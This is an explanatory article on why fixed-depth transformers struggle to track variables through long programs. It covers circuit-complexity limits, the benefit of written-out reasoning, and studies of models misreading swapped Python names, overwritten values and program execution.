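The second program uses only five names. In Python, `a, b = b, a` swaps the contents of a and b:

```
a, b, c, d, e = 1, 2, 3, 4, 5
a, b = b, a
b, c = c, b
print(a, b, c, d, e)
```

The first swap gives 2 1 3 4 5 and the second gives 2 3 1 4 5. In the opposite order, the same two swaps give 3 1 2 4 5, so counting how often each swap occurs is not enough to determine the result. Each swap is a *permutation*, a rearrangement of the five values, and running the program means composing all its permutations in order. There are only 120 possible arrangements, so someone working through the program by hand needs to remember very little at each step.

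Doubling also works for swaps. One layer can combine each pair of neighbouring swaps into a single permutation, and the next can combine neighbouring pairs of those permutations, so three layers can handle eight swaps. This becomes difficult when the number of layers is fixed but the program grows without limit.

Complexity theorists describe this limit with circuits, which are networks of simple gates. The depth of a circuit is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of constant depth can solve using a number of gates that grows polynomially with the length of the input. The gates can have any number of inputs and include majority gates, which allow a circuit to count. A single pass through a transformer belongs to this class if the model has a fixed number of layers and stores its numbers with about log *n* bits of precision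 for a text of *n* tokens. Attention computes weighted averages, and majority gates can do the sums and divisions in constant depth. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a longer text makes this circuit wider but not deeper.

Another class, NC¹, allows the depth to grow with the logarithm of the input length but gives each gate only two inputs. It contains everything in TC⁰. As *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) notes, Barrington proved in 1989 that composing permutations of five objects is *complete* for NC¹, which means that any problem in NC¹ translates into this one. Any permutation of five objects takes at most four swaps, so the swap program is just as hard. If a transformer with a fixed number of layers could run swap programs of every length, TC⁰ would contain every problem in NC¹, and the two classes would be the same. Most complexity theorists believe that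 they differ.

Five is the smallest number of variables for which tracking the swaps doesn't break down into a few rounds of counting. With four or fewer, the order of the swaps can still matter, but the problem does break down this way, and majority gates can do the counting.

The limit on swaps also applies to chains of assignments, because we can rewrite every swap as assignments to fresh names. Swapping a and b, for example, becomes `a2 = b1`, `b2 = a1`, `c2 = c1` and so on. A fixed-depth transformer that could follow chains of any length could therefore also solve every swap program.

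### The assumption behind the limit

Nobody has proved that TC⁰ differs from NC¹. In January 2026, *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) described the separation as widely believed but unproven, and in October Altabaa and colleagues still treated it as a conjecture. A proof doesn't look close, since researchers lack strong lower bounds even for threshold circuits of depth three (*Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs*, 2026).

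In November, Anthropic proved that VP differs from VNP, which settled an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP question. But the proof concerns circuits that add and multiply, and Lance Fortnow writes in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that it provides no technique for separating the traditional classes.

If the conjecture were false, small constant-depth circuits for the swap program would exist, but transformers might still fail on it because TC⁰ is only an upper limit on what they can compute. Altabaa and colleagues cite a proof that fixed-precision transformers cannot recognise some languages in TC⁰.

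He and colleagues also consider a stricter assumption, that a model's numbers keep the same number of bits however long the text becomes. The limit can then be proved without relying on a conjecture. A single pass falls into AC⁰, which has no majority gates, and mathematicians proved in the 1980s that such circuits can't tell whether a long string contains an even or odd number of ones. The model therefore couldn't track even two variables through a long program whose lines either swap a and b or leave them alone, because the result depends on whether the number of swaps is even or odd. Real models do use a fixed number of bits. But AC⁰ circuits also can't decide whether a long string has more ones than zeros, and Altabaa and colleagues trained transformers that do this well, so the stricter assumption seems too pessimistic at the lengths they tried.

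### Why writing the steps down helps

A model can get past the limit by writing out intermediate results. For the swap program, it could write the five values after each line:

```
2 1 3 4 5
2 3 1 4 5
```

To write each row, the model needs only the previous row and the next swap, however long the program is. Each new token gets its own pass through all the layers, so a thousand written steps give a thousand successive passes, each starting from the results of the previous ones.

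He and colleagues tested this with small transformers trained on strings of 8 to 128 permutations. One of the problems used A₅, the 60 permutations of five objects that take an even number of swaps. Models that wrote out the running result after each permutation were right at every length. When the researchers erased these results before the model answered, accuracy fell to chance, which is one in 60 for A₅. Models trained to answer immediately did well only on strings that were short relative to their number of layers, and more layers let them handle longer strings before they failed. Models that wrote fewer steps than there were permutations did not solve the task.

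The theory predicts this fall to chance accuracy for A₅. Changing any one permutation in a string changes the final result, so a model that loses track of part of the string can only guess. He and colleagues rely here on a 2013 result by Miles and Viola. That result must depend on an assumption at least as strong as TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, because otherwise it would prove that the two classes differ, which no one has yet done.

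Erasing the written reasoning lowered open models' scores on two sets of mathematics problems, AIME and MATH-500, by between 52 and 82 percentage points. This is weaker evidence about depth, because nobody knows how well a constant-depth circuit could do on these problems.

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* that a transformer stays inside TC⁰ if the text it writes grows only with the logarithm of the input length *n*. If it writes log₂ *n* symbols from an alphabet of two, for example, it can produce only *n* different texts, and a circuit can check all of them in parallel to find the one the model would write. A logarithmic number of extra layers, however, is enough for the swap program. Layers add more computation than written steps because each layer updates a whole vector at every position, while each written step adds one token. If the length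 of the text may grow polynomially, a transformer can compute anything that an ordinary computer can compute in polynomial time.

The steps also need the right content. He and colleagues prove that replacing them with filler tokens, or with a restatement of the question, reduces accuracy to what a constant-depth circuit could achieve. Filler gives the model more positions but no intermediate result to use in the next pass.

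### What training can find

These results all concern whether suitable weights *exist*. A transformer with a logarithmic number of layers can represent a solution to the connection problem, but Abbe and colleagues show that training does not necessarily find one. In their *cycle task*, the input lists the connections among 2*n* points, which form either one ring or two rings of equal size. The model must determine whether two marked points are connected. If they are, they lie *n* steps apart.

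For GPT-2-type models with 10, 25 and 85 million parameters, the training needed grew roughly exponentially with *n*. The smallest model failed to learn the task within 100,000 training steps when *n* was 7 or more. Following seven steps takes only three rounds of doubling, so a lack of layers probably wasn't the problem.

Abbe and colleagues explain the failure with the *globality degree*, the smallest number of input tokens a model must consider together to learn anything about the answer, given how often each token occurs in the input. In the cycle task, any *n* − 1 connections look the same whether there is one ring or two. A model that has worked out part of the route therefore predicts no better than one that has worked out nothing, and training has no partial success to reinforce. They conjecture that transformers can efficiently learn to beat guessing only when the globality degree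 stays constant as inputs grow. They prove that transformers cannot do so on a version of the task with three rings, where the degree grows, under technical assumptions that include random starting weights and a particular form of gradient descent.

Ordinary chains of assignments are probably easier to learn, because training data usually mixes short chains with long ones. A model can learn to look up a single name by answering one-hop questions, then build on that to answer longer ones. Wu and colleagues trained their small transformer on such a mixture. But a model trained on a mixture can also learn shortcuts. On random networks with routes of one to four steps, Abbe and colleagues' transformer passed 80 per cent accuracy after about 2,000 training steps, apparently helped by cues such as how many connections a point has.

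Altabaa and colleagues compared experiments with seven theories of what transformers can do and found mismatches in both directions. Deciding whether a string has an even number of ones is within TC⁰, yet their transformers couldn't even fit the training data. The *k*-hop task should be hard under a theory that assumes attention can only take uniform averages, but small transformers learned it and handled longer inputs than those in training. Predictions that a task is hard were much more accurate than predictions that it is easy. This makes sense because a task counts as easy if one hand-built solution exists, and training may never find that solution.

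Written steps can also help with learning, but Abbe and colleagues prove, under similar assumptions, that space to write in does not help if training gives no guidance on what to write there. An *inductive scratchpad*, in which the model computes each state from the previous state alone, worked best. With it, models trained on additions of up to 10 digits could add 18-digit numbers, and with a different method, models trained on up to 4 digits could add 26-digit numbers. The rows of five values in the swap program are states of this kind.

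### What follows for larger models

The limit on a single pass applies to every setting of the weights, so more training data cannot lift it. More width helps only a little. If each layer combines three permutations of five objects instead of two, the number of layers needed for 1,000 swaps falls from ten to seven, but each layer must handle 120³ cases, or about 1.7 million. A model that memorised the answers would need an entry for every program, and with ten possible swaps per line, there are 10²⁰ programs of 20 lines.

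In principle, adding layers lets a transformer follow much longer chains of variables. If each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers doubled the distance, the model could follow 4,096 hops, more than would fit in its 1,024-token context. The number of layers therefore can't explain why even the largest GPT-2 lost count of six frogs after two changes. A model that advances one hop per layer, as Wu and colleagues' small transformer roughly seems to in the chains they traced, reaches its limit much earlier.

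This makes precise Marcus's claim that scale alone won't be enough, but for a different reason from his. The doubling procedure works the same way for every name and value, as he requires of an operation over variables, but it still fails when a chain is too long for the number of layers.

The limit may seldom matter for straight-line code, where chains of assignments tend to be short and a program has to fit into the context anyway. The theorems describe behavior as length grows without bound, and don't establish the length at which a particular model starts to fail. A constant-depth circuit can also get nearly all inputs of a task right while failing on some. He and colleagues make this point about tasks that are serial only in the worst case.

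Loops are different, because a few lines of text can take millions of steps to run:

```
for i in range(1000000):
    a, b = b, a
    b, c = c, b
```

This loop has a shortcut. Every three passes return the values to where they started, and 1,000,000 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, so the result is the same as after one pass. If each pass depended on a large and changing set of values, there would usually be no shortcut, and a model would have to write out the steps or run the program.

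## Python programs with swapped names and overwritten values

A model can misread a program that has no loop and no long chain of assignments. In Python, `len` (which returns the length of something) and `print` (which displays it) are built-in functions, but their names work like other variables and a program can rebind them. Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, added a line that swaps two built-in names, then tested whether language models used each name in its new sense. Their shortest example begins like this:

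```
len, print = print, len

def print_len(x):
    "Print the length of x"
```

Without the first line, the body of the function would be `print(len(x))`. After the swap, `print` returns the length of its input and `len` displays its input, so the correct body is `len(print(x))`. Each name requires only one lookup, but the task is difficult because almost every program in a model's training data uses both names in the usual way.

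### A thousand functions with swapped names

Miceli-Barone and colleagues downloaded 559 repositories of Python code from GitHub in December 2022. They picked 1,000 functions at random from those that had a written description and used at least two built-ins. For each one they added a swap line and made a second version of the body in which the two names change places. One of the functions imports a source file. Its swap line is `len, open = open, len`, and the two bodies differ in only two places:

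| Step | Original body | Correct body after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Open the file | `open(path, 'rb')` | `len(path, 'rb')` |
| Measure the bytes that mark a compiled file | `len(MAGIC_NUMBER)` | `open(MAGIC_NUMBER)` |

They then compared the probabilities each model gave to the two bodies. Every model they scored this way always preferred the original body, so accuracy was zero. The table shows how the strength of this preference, measured as a loss, changed with model size.

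| Model family | Parameters | Correlation between size and loss |
|---|---|---|
| OPT (Meta) | 125 million to 13 billion | 0.94 |
| GPT-3, first generation | 350 million to 175 billion | 0.97 |
| InstructGPT | 350 million to 175 billion | 0.94 |
| CodeGen, several programming languages | 350 million to 16 billion | 0.46 |
| CodeGen, further trained on Python | 350 million to 16 billion | 0.10 |
| Codex | 12 and 175 billion | −1.00 |
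| FLAN-T5 (Google) | 80 million to 11 billion | 0.01 |

A positive correlation means that larger models preferred the wrong body more strongly. The first three families consist mainly of text models, while CodeGen and Codex had much more training on code. The figures are rough because each family has only two to six sizes. Codex has two, so its figure shows only that the larger model did better. First-generation GPT-3 models also got worse with size when the researchers swapped functions that are not built into Python, though the preference for the wrong body was weaker.

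This result is what one would expect if scale only adds associations, as Marcus argued, but it could also occur if the swap line affected larger models more. The loss depends both on how much more probability a model gives the usual body without the swap line and on how much the line changes that estimate. Suppose that, without the line, the log-odds in favour of the usual body are 10 for a small model and 20 for a large one. If the line lowers them to 8 and 14, the large model has the higher loss even though the line affected it three times as much. Miceli-Barone and colleagues report no scores without the swap line, so their results don't show whether larger models failed to use the new bindings or used them too little to overcome a stronger bias towards the usual body.

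An incorrect program can also be the more probable text, so the researchers showed chat models both versions and asked which was more likely to be correct. Anthropic's Claude and Claude Instant chose the right one 10 to 18 per cent of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did so less than 4 per cent of the time. Random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The models had to answer with only a number, so they could not write out their reasoning.

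In a separate conversation about `print_len`, ChatGPT correctly explained that calling `len` would now run `print`, and vice versa. Yet it kept giving `print(len(x))` as the correct function body, even after being asked to think step by step. It could state the new bindings but did not apply them when they conflicted with a very familiar expression.

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of this test on models from 2025 or 2026. Related studies suggest that names still mislead newer models in some conditions. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) consistently renamed local variables and found a tension between models' use of informative names and their ability to remain unaffected by renaming.

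*Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 physics code with wrong names, such as "attraction" for a repulsive force. In readable code, the model detected reversed meanings by following the signs in the formulas, and it identified swapped names for nodes and edges from the shapes of the objects. When the model had to restore obfuscated (deliberately hard to read) code, the wrong names ended up in its output, and even "combustion" for repulsion could remain. This case study of a few programs suggests that the model could infer a variable's role from the code but did not always do so.

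The reasoning models that handled Li's random names in Lean theorems had an easier task in one respect, because a random string doesn't have a familiar meaning that is now wrong, as a swapped `len` does.

### Hundreds of values for one name

The swap line gives each name a second value. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, went up to 400 values per name. Their texts look roughly like this, with up to 46 names:

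```
tools: hammer; landform: dune; visual art: mural;
landform: valley; tools: chisel; visual art: fresco; ...
```

At the end, the model has to give the current value of each name. Wang and Sun adapted their test from psychology experiments on *proactive interference*, in which older memories get in the way of newer ones.

Accuracy fell by a roughly constant amount each time the number of values per name doubled. With few updates, the wrong answers were mostly values assigned just before the final update. With more updates, they came from further back, and with the most updates, models also gave values that had never appeared. The errors with few updates are what one would expect from a model that finds the right name but cannot tell that name's assignments apart, since a basic induction head matches all of them equally well.

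When the stream listed all the updates for one name before those for the next, accuracy stayed almost perfect up to a threshold that depended on the model, then dropped to near zero.

In another experiment, Wang and Sun kept the text at the same length, with 46 names and at least 125 values for each, and changed only how many names the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right when it had to report two names, but less than 5 per cent right when it had to report all 46. Each name had just as many old values in both cases, so old values alone can't have caused the failure. Because the instructions listed the relevant names before the stream began, the model may have been able to track two names while reading but not 46. It may also have had trouble producing so many answers in a row.

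Telling models to forget earlier values hardly helped, and for some models, errors clustered around the place where the instruction appeared. It worked better to add a fake exchange in which the user had already asked about the earlier updates and received an answer. With this exchange, Gemini 2.0 Flash was as accurate at 150 updates per name as it had been at 30 to 45 without it.

Written-out reasoning improved accuracy in only one of four comparisons between a reasoning model and its ordinary counterpart. This is consistent with the theory that written steps help with long sequences of dependent calculations, because finding the latest value only requires comparing positions. Copying out the updates also takes a lot of text, and the reasoning models ran out of output space at around 4,600 updates (100 values for each of 46 names).

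Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, asked 39 models for either the first or the last value given to a name. Average accuracy on the last value fell from 94 per cent with three values per name to 3 per cent with 300. Average accuracy on the first value was still 96 per cent with 50 values per name, but fell to 25 per cent with 300. Every model did better on first values than on last values. Chattaraj and Raj suggest that early tokens have more influence because every later position can attend to them, but they did not look inside any model to check.

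The two studies disagree about the effect of model size. Wang and Sun found that larger models lost accuracy more slowly, whereas the length of text a model can accept made no significant difference. Chattaraj and Raj found that size helped with first values but not significantly with last ones. Chattaraj and Raj's size figures are doubtful, however, because they had to estimate the sizes of closed models, and they list GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano all at 2.5 trillion parameters. Wang and Sun limited their analysis to open models to avoid this problem.

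Chattaraj and Raj's own results for the Llama models, whose sizes are public, are mixed. The score the two researchers use for last values combines accuracy across all update counts and has a maximum of about 188.

| Model | Score for last values |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 57.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 87.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 57.2 |

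Larger models clearly did better up to 70 billion parameters, but the largest model did no better than the one with 8 billion. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 170.3, far above all of these, so the average of 3 per cent with 300 values does not represent the best models.

OpenAI's reasoning model o1 recalled first values perfectly even with 300 values per name, yet scored only 22.0 on last values. A model would get that score if it were always right with three values and always wrong with ten or more (assuming straight lines between the tested points). Such a sudden collapse may have more to do with the format or length of o1's answers than with binding.

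### Boxes, stories and training on code

Most text changes a binding only a few times. In 2023 Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster tested whether language models could track more changes, using descriptions of seven boxes. Each description lists what is in every box, then gives up to 12 changes, such as taking the car out of Box 0 and putting a plane in. The model has to state the final contents. GPT-3.5 could do this to some extent, while the similar GPT-3 apparently could not. Kim and Schuster suspected that GPT-3.5 had learned it from computer code, but OpenAI had published too little about the two models to confirm this or rule it out.

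In *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024) compared open models with versions of the same size that had further training on code. The code-trained versions of Llama 2 13B, Llama 2 70B and DeepSeek 7B were consistently better at tracking boxes whose contents had changed. The gains were small for Llama 2 7B and Gemma. Extra training on mathematics gave no consistent benefit.

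They scored changed and unchanged boxes separately. The original Llama with 7 billion parameters scored 29 per cent overall, but it was right about 98 per cent of the unchanged boxes and 4 per cent of the changed ones. It could copy a binding from the text but hardly ever update one, which the overall score doesn't show. Even the best model in the study, a 70-billion-parameter Code Llama also trained to follow instructions, was right about only 65 per cent of the changed boxes.

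These comparisons separate the effect of training data from that of model size better than the comparison between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 does. A model can improve without more parameters, although the Llama 2 results suggest that larger models benefit more from code. Kim and colleagues plausibly suggest that code may give a stronger training signal than prose because writing correct code depends on keeping track of variables. However, the code models were also trained on more data, at least 500 billion extra tokens for Code Llama and 2 trillion for DeepSeek-Coder. A stricter control would train the base models on an equal amount of additional ordinary text. The mathematics models are only a partial control because some of them had far less extra data.

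Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) found the ability in much smaller models that do not specialise in code, in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*. In their short stories, people carry objects from place to place, and readers and models are asked where one object ends up. Human readers with a time limit chose the right place 79 per cent of the time. Pythia matched them at 410 million parameters and reached 90 per cent at 12 billion. Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, with about 70 billion parameters each, made almost no errors, even on stories where human accuracy dropped.

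Replacing the objects with invented words made little difference, so the models were not relying on where such objects usually are. The researchers also varied how recently the object had appeared in the story, to check that models and people were not just remembering the end of the text.

Differences between the two tasks probably explain much of the gap. A Pythia model passes the story test if it gives the right place a higher probability than the wrong one. When the Pythia models had to write the answer, they did no better than chance. The story question is also about a single object, which is in one place at a time. Moving a map from Box 6 to Box 2 changes two lists, and the model has to reproduce a list in full. Pythia's training data also include some code, so its success doesn't show that training on prose alone is enough.

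As of May 2026, little was known about how pretrained models update a binding internally. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) notes that earlier studies had examined state changes only in small models trained for the purpose, while studies of pretrained models covered bindings that stay fixed.

### Predicting what a program will do

Programs with loops can rebind a variable far more often than the texts about boxes do. In two 2021 papers, Jacob Austin, Maxwell Nye and colleagues at Google reported that language models did badly when they had to state a program's output immediately, and better when they first wrote out intermediate steps in a "scratchpad".

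Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, repeated this kind of comparison with much harder programs. They made 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs, mostly solutions to programming contests. Without running any code, the models had to predict each case's output for a short run and a long run, and the values of certain variables during and after a loop in the long run.

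One program reads a string of zeros and ones and updates two counts and a running total at each character. It runs on a string of five characters and on one of 1,002, for which the correct output is 251502. Another question is what values the variables hold just before the 502nd pass through the loop, when the total is 63,250.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers, excluding the few requests that got no response. "Off" means the researchers set written-out reasoning to the provider's lowest level.

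| Model | Reasoning | Output, short run | Output, long run | Variables inside the loop | Variables after the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | high | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| | off | 46.2 | 32.9 | 7.8 | 12.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | high | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 |
| | off | 19.2 | 14.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| GLM-5.3 | high | 87.2 | 64.5 | 36.2 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | high | 82.0 | 44.2 | 16.5 | 14.5 |
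| | off | 12.2 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Written-out reasoning raised overall accuracy by 33 to 55 percentage points, so the finding from 2021 still holds. The reasoning mattered most for the values of variables, which the models almost never got right without it. But the providers' settings are not equivalent, and the test did not include the strongest models available in October 2026.

Accuracy was also lower on longer runs. With reasoning on, 339 correct answers about Python programs became wrong when the input changed from the short run to the long one, and only 26 wrong answers became correct. The number of updates may not be the cause, because the input for the long run also changes the numbers in the calculation and sometimes the path through the program.

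The last column is the most interesting for binding. GPT-5.6 Sol predicted the output of the long run in 77 per cent of cases but the variables after the loop in only 63.5 per cent, although both questions concern the same run. This is probably partly because all the requested variables have to be right, while the output may depend on just one. The model may also have sometimes recognised a contest problem and calculated the answer by a different method, so that it could get the output right without following the variables. Chen and colleagues point out that accuracy doesn't show whether a model followed the variables or used another method.

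Library code was much harder. On 120 questions about a routine from the Python package NetworkX, GPT-5.6 Sol answered six correctly and the other models got none right. One routine can't represent library code in general, but the result shows that a model can be far from able to replace an interpreter.

Training on records of program execution improves such predictions. Meta's Code World Model learned from Python traces that list the variables after each line. Chen and colleagues report that adding these traces to the training of a version with 8 billion parameters raised its accuracy on CRUXEval, a benchmark of 800 short functions, from 44.6 to 73.9 per cent. *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026) extends the idea to models that predict the program's state after a debugger command, such as running to a chosen line.

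### Programming with an interpreter

These scores seem hard to reconcile with what models do in practice. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on tasks and then gives the same tasks to models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models are improving rapidly at work relevant to AI research and development. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in METR's original results, the length of the tasks that leading models could complete doubled every four months.

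If a long programming task required a model to use variables correctly 500 times and it could not repair any mistakes, it would need to be 99.86 per cent reliable on each use to succeed half the time (0.9986⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.5). If it found and fixed nine mistakes out of ten, 98.6 per cent would be enough. Success at long tasks is therefore good evidence that models usually get ordinary variables right, but the first-attempt reliability it implies depends on how many mistakes they correct later.

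Coding agents can correct these errors in several ways. The software around the model runs the code, returns error messages and test results, and lets the model try again. An agent that needs to know a variable's value after 501 passes through a loop can add a line that prints it. Chen and colleagues therefore treat an agent's score as a measure of the model and its software together. Newsroom America reports that models remain weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding, where a computer can often check the result. These checks also provide the reward for reinforcement learning during training.

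The Code World Model gives some direct evidence that predicting execution and repairing software are different skills. The traces that added 29 points on CRUXEval barely changed the smaller version's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems (18.6 per cent before and 18.4 after). Poor variable tracking may not have limited that model's score, or running the code may have made up for it.

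Better prediction of a program's execution did help models solve contest programming problems. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) trained models to describe a program's execution step by step, then had them write several solutions and choose among them by simulating the tests. This could be useful where running code is slow, as in one machine-learning benchmark where some runs take up to nine hours.

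Running the code would have settled the argument with ChatGPT about `print_len`. After the swap, `print(len(x))` displays x and then raises an error, because the inner call returns `None`, which has no length.

Other mistakes raise no error. In another trial, Miceli-Barone and colleagues showed GPT-3.5 two correct programs with swapped names, then asked it to write a third after a line that swapped `any` and `all`. The function had to check that all the numbers in x were positive and at least one number in y was negative. GPT-3.5 used both names in their old sense, so its program checked that at least one number in x was positive and all the numbers in y were negative. The program would pass a test with x = [1] and y = [−1], but an input such as x = [1, −1] with the same y would expose the mistake.
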